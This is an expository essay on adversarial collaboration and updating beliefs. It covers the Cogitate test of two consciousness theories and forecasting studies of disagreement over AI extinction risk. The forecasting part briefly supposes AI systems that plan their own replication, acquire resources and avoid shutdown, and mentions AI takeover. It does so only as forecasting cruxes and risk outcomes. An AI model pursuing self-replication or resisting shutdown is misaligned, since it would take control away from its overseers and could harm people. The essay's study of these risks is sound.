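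Either revision could be an improvement, and announcing it before the animal results is the right way to test it. But the 2025 result remains a failure under either revision, because the camp had accepted the earlier criteria. Dehaene is not an author of the protocol, so some of the change may reflect differences among GNWT's supporters. In a February 2026 lecture at the Collège de France, Dehaene (2026) said that ignition should accompany every conscious perception but last longer only when people need to process the information. On that account, a blank screen that people notice should still cause a brief ignition, so he still needs to assume that they did not notice it.

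### How an auxiliary assumption absorbs the blame

Both defences rely on a problem associated with the philosophers Pierre Duhem and W. V. Quine. A theory rarely implies an experimental result without auxiliary assumptions, which are claims outside its core, such as "participants notice when the picture disappears". If the result doesn't appear, the theory or at least one of the assumptions is false, but the experiment alone doesn't show which.

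Bayes' rule gives a way to divide the blame. Suppose a theory has a probability of 80% and an independent auxiliary assumption has a probability of 60%. If both are true, the result is certain. Otherwise it has a 50% chance of appearing. Both are true with probability 0.80 × 0.60, or 48%, so the chance that the result fails to appear is half of the remaining 52%, or 26%. The revised probabilities are then:

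*theory = (0.80 × 0.40 × 0.50) ÷ 0.26 ≈ 62%*

*auxiliary = (0.60 × 0.20 × 0.50) ÷ 0.26 ≈ 23%*

A proponent who still favours the theory after this failure is therefore reasoning correctly, provided they really did doubt the auxiliary beforehand. Had they been 95% sure of it, the theory's probability would have fallen to about 17%. A proponent can thus protect a theory by remembering less confidence in the auxiliary than they actually had. Recording that confidence before the experiment would prevent this. Further failures lower the theory's probability more. If a second test relies on a different auxiliary, again with a probability of 60%, and also fails, the theory's probability drops from 62% to 39%.

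Cogitate's predictions depended on several auxiliary assumptions. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledged that they could not directly test the mathematics of IIT or the computational idea behind GNWT, so they tested where in the brain each camp thought its mechanism was. According to Negro's *(Dis)confirming theories of consciousness and their predictions* (2024), IIT's proponents need a particular formula for phi to get from the theory to the back of the brain, as well as the anatomical claim that neurons there form the right kind of grid. GNWT's proponents assume that broadcasting requires neurons with long-range connections and that these are densest in the prefrontal cortex. Either camp could respond to a failed prediction by giving up its anatomical assumptions and keeping its theory. If a prediction needs two independent auxiliary assumptions, each with a 60% probability of being true,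 a single failure might lower the theory's probability only from 80% to 72%.

### Was it a fair test of the theories?

Some critics doubt that the two theories were rivals. Olivia Carter, a psychologist at the University of Melbourne, told Quanta that "they are testing totally different things", since IIT concerns the content of experience while GNWT has more to do with working memory and attention. The problem extends well beyond this pair. *Methodological issues in consciousness research* (Kirkeby-Hinrup, Stephens and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found at least 29 theories, each with its own working definition of consciousness. This objection limits what the results imply about the theories, but the camps made conflicting predictions about the same recordings, and some of those predictions failed.

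Dehaene complained that IIT faced easier tests. He had a point about the first question, because the consortium treated decoding as non-critical for IIT, on the grounds that the theory is about how a network affects itself and not about what an outsider can read from it. Since a failure there would have done IIT little damage, its success should count as only weak support for the theory, and for Boly's victory claim as far as that relies on decoding. On timing, however, IIT faced the harder test, because it needed both lasting activity and lasting information about the picture, while GNWT was judged mainly on activity.

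Other theories make many of the same predictions. Higher-order theories, in which a mental state is conscious only if the brain represents it in a further state, often involve the prefrontal cortex, and several rivals of IIT also place consciousness at the back of the brain. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige (2026), in *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, argue that a test like Cogitate therefore counts against "a class of prediction" and not a single theory. This gives onlookers good reason to draw conclusions about the role of brain regions before drawing any about IIT or GNWT.

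The number of theories is also a problem. Alex Lepauvre, a member of the consortium, noted in a press release from the German news service idw that there are more than twenty, and said, "We've tested two". Kirkeby-Hinrup and colleagues consider it unfeasible to cover them all with projects that take years and cost millions. With 24 theories there are 276 possible pairs. The overlap between predictions makes the task easier, because one experiment can count against several theories at once, but that experiment can't separate the theories that made the same prediction.

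Negro thinks critics are wrong to want experiments to eliminate theories. He builds on Lakatos. Kahneman also used Lakatos's distinction between theories that improve and theories that merely survive. In Negro's view, scientists can reasonably keep a theory's core while they revise the assumptions around it, and Dehaene was rational to defend GNWT until the second Cogitate experiment was complete. Failed predictions still matter because they limit how the theory can change. They should matter more when the prediction is close to the core, the prediction is distinctive, and the theory was not built to explain the finding. A prediction about brain location should therefore carry less weight than one that follows almost directly from the theory. Negro leaves open how to turn these criteria into numbers, and without numbers a defender can always ask for another experiment.

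Weighting predictions in advance makes that harder. Cogitate's members ranked theirs by how central they were to each theory and how well each recording method could test them. The INTREPID consortium, another of the Templeton-funded collaborations, goes further by asking theorists to state their confidence in each prediction. It compares IIT with neurorepresentationalism and with a theory based on active inference, the idea that the brain chooses what to sample in order to reduce its uncertainty. Robinson, Corcoran and colleagues (2025) describe one of its experiments in *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*. A moving pattern makes a stationary target seem to vanish. Participants either move their eyes to where they last saw it or keep their eyes still while the display moves to produce the same image on the retina. If active inference is necessary for changes in experience,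 the target should reappear sooner when participants move their eyes.

The other two camps predict either no difference or a difference in the same direction, with less confidence. A positive result would therefore separate the theories only modestly, while a null result would be strong evidence against the active-inference theory. Robinson and colleagues plan to combine all the experiments in a single Bayesian analysis that takes the stated confidences into account. The theorists choose these confidences themselves, so they could protect a theory by claiming low confidence in its riskier predictions. But they would have to do so publicly and before seeing the results, and successful predictions would add little support for a theory if all of them were made with low confidence.

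McQueen and Müller (2026), in *Theoretical adversarial collaboration*, propose a template with a stricter condition for publication, meant for disputes that experiments can't readily settle. An advocate and a critic first agree on what would shift their views. The critic then builds the strongest version of the theory, under the advocate's supervision, and develops objections to it. The advocate responds using ideas already published. They publish only if the critic concedes that a new and non-obvious argument answers an objection, or the advocate concedes that the theory needs revision or new concepts.

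McQueen and Müller followed their own template in *Realism about the external world* (2026). Müller defended the view that first-person states are more fundamental than the physical world, and McQueen, a realist, attacked it. They report that the objections led to new developments in the view, and leave readers to decide whether it now succeeds. Requiring a concession or a new argument would make it hard to publish two incompatible claims of victory. However, the participants themselves judge whether they have made progress, and collaborations that make none stay unpublished, so the published ones would make the method look more successful than it is. For experiments, it would be safer to publish every result and apply the template only to the theorists' discussion. A theorist who blamed a failed prediction on an auxiliary assumption would then have to state the revised assumption and name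 a result that would count against it.

### What onlookers concluded

At the New York event, the presenters showed a chart with successes in green and failures in red, which encouraged the audience to pick a winner. IIT had more green, and the audience reacted as if the theory had won, although the project leaders insisted that nobody had. Counting green marks also ignores the weights that the adversaries had agreed on. The clearest concession that evening concerned a separate matter, a 25-year-old bet that the neuroscientist Christof Koch admitted losing to the philosopher David Chalmers because researchers had not yet pinned down the brain activity that corresponds to consciousness.

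The reaction soon became hostile. Zimmer (2025) reports in The New York Times that the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau reviewed the paper for *Nature* in July 2023 and objected that the consortium had not specified carefully enough where in the brain it would test each prediction. Lau, who has his own theory of consciousness, then helped write an open letter that called IIT pseudoscience. It appeared that September with 124 signatories, who argued that the experiment had not tested IIT's fundamental claims. When some of them argued their case at greater length in 2025, Tononi and his colleagues replied that the letter "had much fervor and little fact".

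The letter is poor evidence that Cogitate changed minds in either direction. Its signatories cited criticisms of IIT that predated the results, and many may have already rejected the theory. Lau told Zimmer that he did not think the findings had "done anything to the theories". Anil Seth, a neuroscientist who praised the study, was more hopeful about onlookers. He said the best result of a successful collaboration is that "other people may change their minds".

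Onlookers seem to have changed how they work. FORRT's *IIT vs. GNWT and the meaning of evidence in consciousness science* (2023) summarises a post by Steve Fleming, who was about to start a collaboration on higher-order theories. Fleming worried about how people had portrayed the results, and drew lessons for his own project about where predictions come from and which background assumptions they need. He also wrote that without Cogitate, he and his colleagues would probably have run ordinary studies.

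Commentary since then has been sceptical of the whole field. The Transmitter's *Revisiting the neural correlates of consciousness* (2026) describes consciousness science as at an "impasse". Highfield (2026), in *Are grand theories of consciousness a load of cobblers?*, reports that Melvyn Goodale and Adrian Owen, a past president and the president-elect of the association that hosted the New York event, doubt that grand theories have been worthwhile. An onlooker could reasonably respond to Cogitate by losing confidence in both theories, and a vote on which theory won would not record that change. But these are the views of a few prominent people, and none of these accounts cites a survey of researchers' confidence before and after the results, so it is unknown how far the audience changed its views.

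More results should follow. In Cogitate's other experiment, faces and objects flash up while people play a video game, which then stops so they can say whether they saw anything. Dehaene preferred this design because it compares seen with unseen pictures. McQueen and Müller said in July 2026 that its results and data were still being released. INTREPID was collecting data in December 2025, and the animal researchers published their plans in February 2026. Organisers could still ask specialists for their probabilities before and after those two projects report.

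## Forecasters and AI risk: long debate, little convergence

Forecasters routinely supply before-and-after probabilities for each person, which are missing from both the Cogitate record and the recollections that Isch and colleagues gathered. In 2022 and 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, with which Philip Tetlock is affiliated, collected such probabilities on how likely AI is to wipe out humanity this century, a question on which opinions differ unusually widely.

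Its first study, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, ran from June to October 2022. It included 89 superforecasters, generalists with a record of high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, and 80 experts on various threats to humanity. Participants forecast alone, then in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, then in mixed teams, and finally after seeing another team's reasoning. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments, so participants had reason to argue well and to listen.

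Neither group persuaded the other much. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%, although the two groups often agreed about AI's near future. Some readers blamed the format. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had never encountered the arguments for AI risk and could not absorb them in a few months while also debating a dozen other questions.

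### Eight weeks on one question

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, tested that suspicion with a smaller and more intensive collaboration in April and May 2023. They recruited 11 "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, and the organisers expected each to put the risk above 10%. The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse of population or output lasting at least a million years.

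The two groups argued on a private forum for eight weeks. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other side, usually with a moderator. On these calls, they summarised each other's views and looked for questions that might change them. The sceptics read a series of essays on AI risk and asked specialists questions. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

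The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. In log odds, the scale on which evidence adds up under Bayes' rule, the sceptics' median moved about 3% of the way to the concerned group's starting median, and the concerned group's moved about 5% of the way to the sceptics'.

Even these figures probably overstate what the debate achieved. Five sceptics raised their forecasts, but four lowered them, and the group's mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%. Among the concerned, six people lowered their forecasts and nobody raised one. Three of the six credited the attention that the public and policymakers had begun to pay to AI risk after the recent release of GPT-4. One of these three went from 60% to 30%, partly for that reason. Of the other three, one cited a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arose, one had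 moved some probability from catastrophe to a non-fatal AI takeover, and one gave no reason. There was no comparison group that followed the news but didn't debate, so we can't tell how much of the change would have happened anyway.

### What a crux can be expected to do

Participants also searched for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their view on the larger dispute. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas, most of them about whether a particular event would happen by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues then asked each participant how likely the most promising events were and what they would believe about catastrophe if each one happened.

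In one of their illustrations, a concerned participant starts at 25% and gives some event a 20% chance. If it happens, the forecast drops to 6.2%. If it doesn't, the forecast rises to 29.7%. The two possible forecasts, weighted by their chances, average back to the starting point:

*(0.20 × 6.2%) + (0.80 × 29.7%) = 1.24% + 23.76% = 25%*

Weighted by their probability, the possible changes in a person's forecast have to average out to zero, because anyone who expects the answer to lower their forecast on average should lower it now. The answer can still be informative. Rosenberg and colleagues measured how informative it is by how much it should improve the person's log score, a measure of accuracy that heavily penalises confident errors. This crux would provide about 5% of the improvement that the person could get from knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. The best crux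 provided about 5% for the median concerned participant and about 10% for the median sceptic.

By the same rule, a sceptic whose forecast is 0.1% cannot consistently believe there is more than a one-in-ten chance that they will later forecast 1% or higher, because their expected future forecast would then be above 0.1%.

The crux that did most to bring the two groups together was whether METR or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrated the crux's effect with a typical pair they named Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk at 0.20% and Yael put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. If METR reported such capabilities, Blake would rise to 0.22% and Yael to 30.5%, widening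 the gap to about 30.3 points. If it didn't, Yael would drop to 19.4%, Blake would hardly move, and the gap would shrink to 19.2 points.

Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%. Rosenberg and colleagues combined these into a single figure of 22.17% by taking the geometric mean of the odds. The expected gap is then:

*(0.2217 × 30.3) + (0.7783 × 19.2) ≈ 21.7 points*

On this plain measure the crux narrows the gap by about 1.0 point. Rosenberg and colleagues give the new gap as 21.48, a narrowing of 1.2 points. They seem to have taken a 5.35% reduction calculated on a logarithmic scale and applied it to the 22.7 points. On that scale, disagreement is what each person would gain in log score by adopting the other's forecast if the other were right, added together. For forecasts *p* and *q* this comes to:

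*disagreement = (p − q) × (log odds of p − log odds of q)*

Blake and Yael's disagreement starts at 1.13 and would average 1.07 once they knew the answer. By either measure, about 95% of it would remain.

The result also depends on whose probability one uses. With Yael's 31.5%, the gap should not shrink at all, because Yael's two possible forecasts average back to 22.9%. With Blake's 15%, it should shrink by 1.8 points, because Blake thinks Yael is overestimating the chance of a finding. A crux can therefore be expected to produce much convergence only if the two people already disagree about how it will turn out. Blake and Yael disagreed far more about 2100 than about 2030.

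The group medians for some other cruxes show how little the two sides' uncertainties overlapped. (Each figure is a separate median, so the rows needn't average back to the groups' starting forecasts.)

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens / if not | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if it happens / if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar project finds the three capabilities | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
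| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| AI solves one of several famous mathematics problems | 10% | 20% / 23.8% | 20% | 0.12% / 0.1% |

### Why the gap stayed open

Misunderstanding explains little of the disagreement. At the end, participants listed the best arguments on each side, and each group's account of its opponents' arguments largely matched what the opponents had written. The sceptics had also done the reading that Alexander thought was missing. Still, some participants complained that the other side had misunderstood them, and listing an argument is a fairly low standard of understanding. A stricter test would have asked people to rate summaries of their own position without knowing which side had written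 them.

Different expectations about the more distant future explain more of the disagreement. Both groups thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains (the median probabilities were 90% for sceptics and 88% for the concerned). But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Sceptics expected a long tail of tasks that still need people, slow progress in robotics, and delays in adopting new technology.

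The groups were much closer on a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including the loss of half the population or a severe fall in well-being. The concerned group's median was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* concludes from this that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe. That is a fair reading, but this agreement is on a different question from the original dispute. For the same outcomes before 2100, the medians were 35% and 7.6%. The original gap was not only about whether a few people would survive, since the concerned group put the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity by 2100 at 32% and the sceptics put it at 1%.

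Wording may explain some of the remaining disagreement. A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary thought that extinction was perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes in general, and that focusing on it could be misleading. The reader also asked whether AI would count as having "displaced" humans if people deferred to AI advisers that served them well.

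Rosenberg and colleagues suspected that people differed more deeply in which outcome they treat as the default. As a concerned participant they call Teshi described it, sceptics list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply their probabilities, while the concerned list the things that must go right for it to survive. With four steps at 50% each, the first method puts the risk of extinction at about 6% and the second at about 94%. Both calculations are arithmetically correct, and eight weeks of arguing about individual steps won't settle which list to start from. Sceptics also distrusted long theoretical arguments and wanted demonstrations, which is why the METR question mattered to them.

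Social influence is harder to separate from evidence. For each group, the most informative question resolving by 2030 was whether people like them would change their minds. The median sceptic would not change their own estimate at all if prominent alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, halved theirs. Loyalty could explain this, but Rosenberg and colleagues thought it more likely that participants saw a change of mind by someone they trust as a sign of new evidence.

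### Stubbornness or a reasonable response?

The study is weaker evidence for Kahneman's pessimism than it appears from its headline numbers. Participants had no unwelcome result to explain away in 2023, because the cruxes would not resolve for years. They mostly exchanged arguments, and people have little reason to change their minds when they hear an argument they have already discounted. As Rosenberg and colleagues put it, the two sides "did not get very much new evidence".

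However, an opponent's considered opinion is itself evidence. A sceptic who saw even a 5% chance that the concerned group's 25% was right, and otherwise held to 0.1%, would arrive at about 1.3%, over ten times the sceptics' final median. Staying near 0.1% therefore requires being almost certain that the other side's reasoning is unreliable. Sceptics could reply that they had already taken the experts' views into account after learning of them in 2022, and that no one has a record of accurate forecasts about events 80 years away. That seems a reasonable defence of not moving further in 2023, but it doesn't justify their original confidence. Nobody knows what the right update was here, whereas McDiarmid could compare psychologists' updates with a replication result.

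The conditional forecasts are the closest equivalent to the commitments that Kahneman distrusted, and there are already signs that they are unreliable. Concerned participants mostly predicted that new AI policies would barely change their estimates, yet a few then made large changes because of policy attention alone. When asked for a ten-minute forecast, the concerned group gave a median 37% chance of catastrophe if AI caused two escalating disasters by 2030. After about an hour's work on the same question, the median was 17%, which meant the disasters would now lower the group's estimate rather than raise it. Adversaries could later depart from such forecasts in good faith because they hadn't thought hard enough when making them.

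### Who took part, and who paid

The choice of participants made convergence less likely. The organisers picked people because they disagreed strongly, and the sceptics still put the risk below 1% after a tournament with many experts. The superforecasters most open to the case for AI risk may therefore have been ineligible. The organisers also looked for collaborative people who communicated well, which should have helped.

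Sceptics had the extra reading and the sessions with specialists, so the project tested whether closer study makes sceptics worry more. It was a weaker test of whether concerned participants would worry less after studying the sceptics' case equally closely.

Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that employs specialists in AI risk, paid for the project. Its staff also recommended concerned participants and suggested reading for the sceptics, and under the rules its researchers would judge whether AI had caused a catastrophe. A critic could fairly object to one organisation having so many roles. But the project did not convert the sceptics, if that was what the funder hoped for, and Tetlock, a leading advocate of adversarial collaboration, co-authored a report that found very little convergence.

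The most serious limitation is the small sample. With 11 people in each group, the median is a single person's forecast. Rosenberg and colleagues could not reliably rank many of the cruxes against one another, and they dropped 13 forecasts because they were logically incoherent. Their results are good evidence that these 22 people hardly converged, but much weaker evidence about experts and forecasters in general.

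### How the forecasts have fared

The Forecasting Research Institute has since scored 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. In 2022, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. Across this and three other AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

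Experts gave each of the four outcomes between two and four times the probability that superforecasters did. If the four were independent, together they would favour the experts' picture of AI progress by about 65 to 1. They are far from independent, since general improvement in language models contributed to all of them, so the true figure could be closer to the 3 to 1 that a single result would justify. Even 3 to 1 is a reason for superforecasters to give the experts' views on AI progress more weight than they did in 2022.

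It is a much weaker reason to adopt the experts' views on extinction. The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between a participant's accuracy and their estimate of long-term risk.

The 2023 cruxes are separate questions, most of them with deadlines in 2030. The mathematics crux was whether AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of Hilbert's unsolved problems or an unsolved Millennium Prize problem, as decided by a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers. Most participants thought this unlikely. Judging by the 2023 medians, a yes should hardly change either group's estimate of the risk, so it could leave their disagreement almost unchanged.

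Another crux was whether AI would out-forecast the median of a team of ten superforecasters on 100 standard questions. The concerned group gave this a 33% chance and the sceptics 19%. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that the very best human forecasters still had a small lead over AI but would probably lose it within about six months. Matching them on other questions would not resolve the crux, which depends on the specified contest.

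The METR crux has the strictest conditions. An evaluator must establish all three capabilities, in the real world or a close simulation, and if evaluators disagree, a panel must determine what most of them believe. A model that shows only one of the capabilities would not be enough, nor would an alarming incident that no evaluator has assessed against all three. If no evaluator has found all three, that shouldn't count fully in the sceptics' favour until the end of 2030.

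### An audience moves further in an hour

If familiar arguments carry little new information, people hearing them for the first time should change their views more. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, found that pattern at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Nate Soares, also one of the five alignment researchers named in the 2023 crux, argued for about 13 minutes that advanced AI threatens human extinction. Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

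Of roughly 180 people present, 89 completed surveys both before and after. Each chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 stayed in the same range.

| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Mean change |
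|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The groups started from similar estimates, so the newcomers were not simply catching up with better-informed people. The drop in the experts' estimates comes from two people and could easily be due to chance.

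This was a persuasive talk with a critical interviewer, and no adversary helped to design it or argued a competing case at equal length. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote both the book under discussion and the study. The audience had chosen to attend, and its starting median of about 50% was far above the 5% that AI researchers gave in answer to a similar question in 2023. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may have felt pressure to report more concern after the talk, even in an anonymous poll. They also asked about familiarity only after the talk, when people it had impressed might have been more inclined to say they had known little before.

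The newcomers' confidence in their estimates also rose the most, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, after about an hour. This could be because they learned something new, but it could equally be because they heard one side argued well and didn't yet know the best replies. Running the same survey at a talk by a sceptic, and again a few months after each event, would help to distinguish these explanations.
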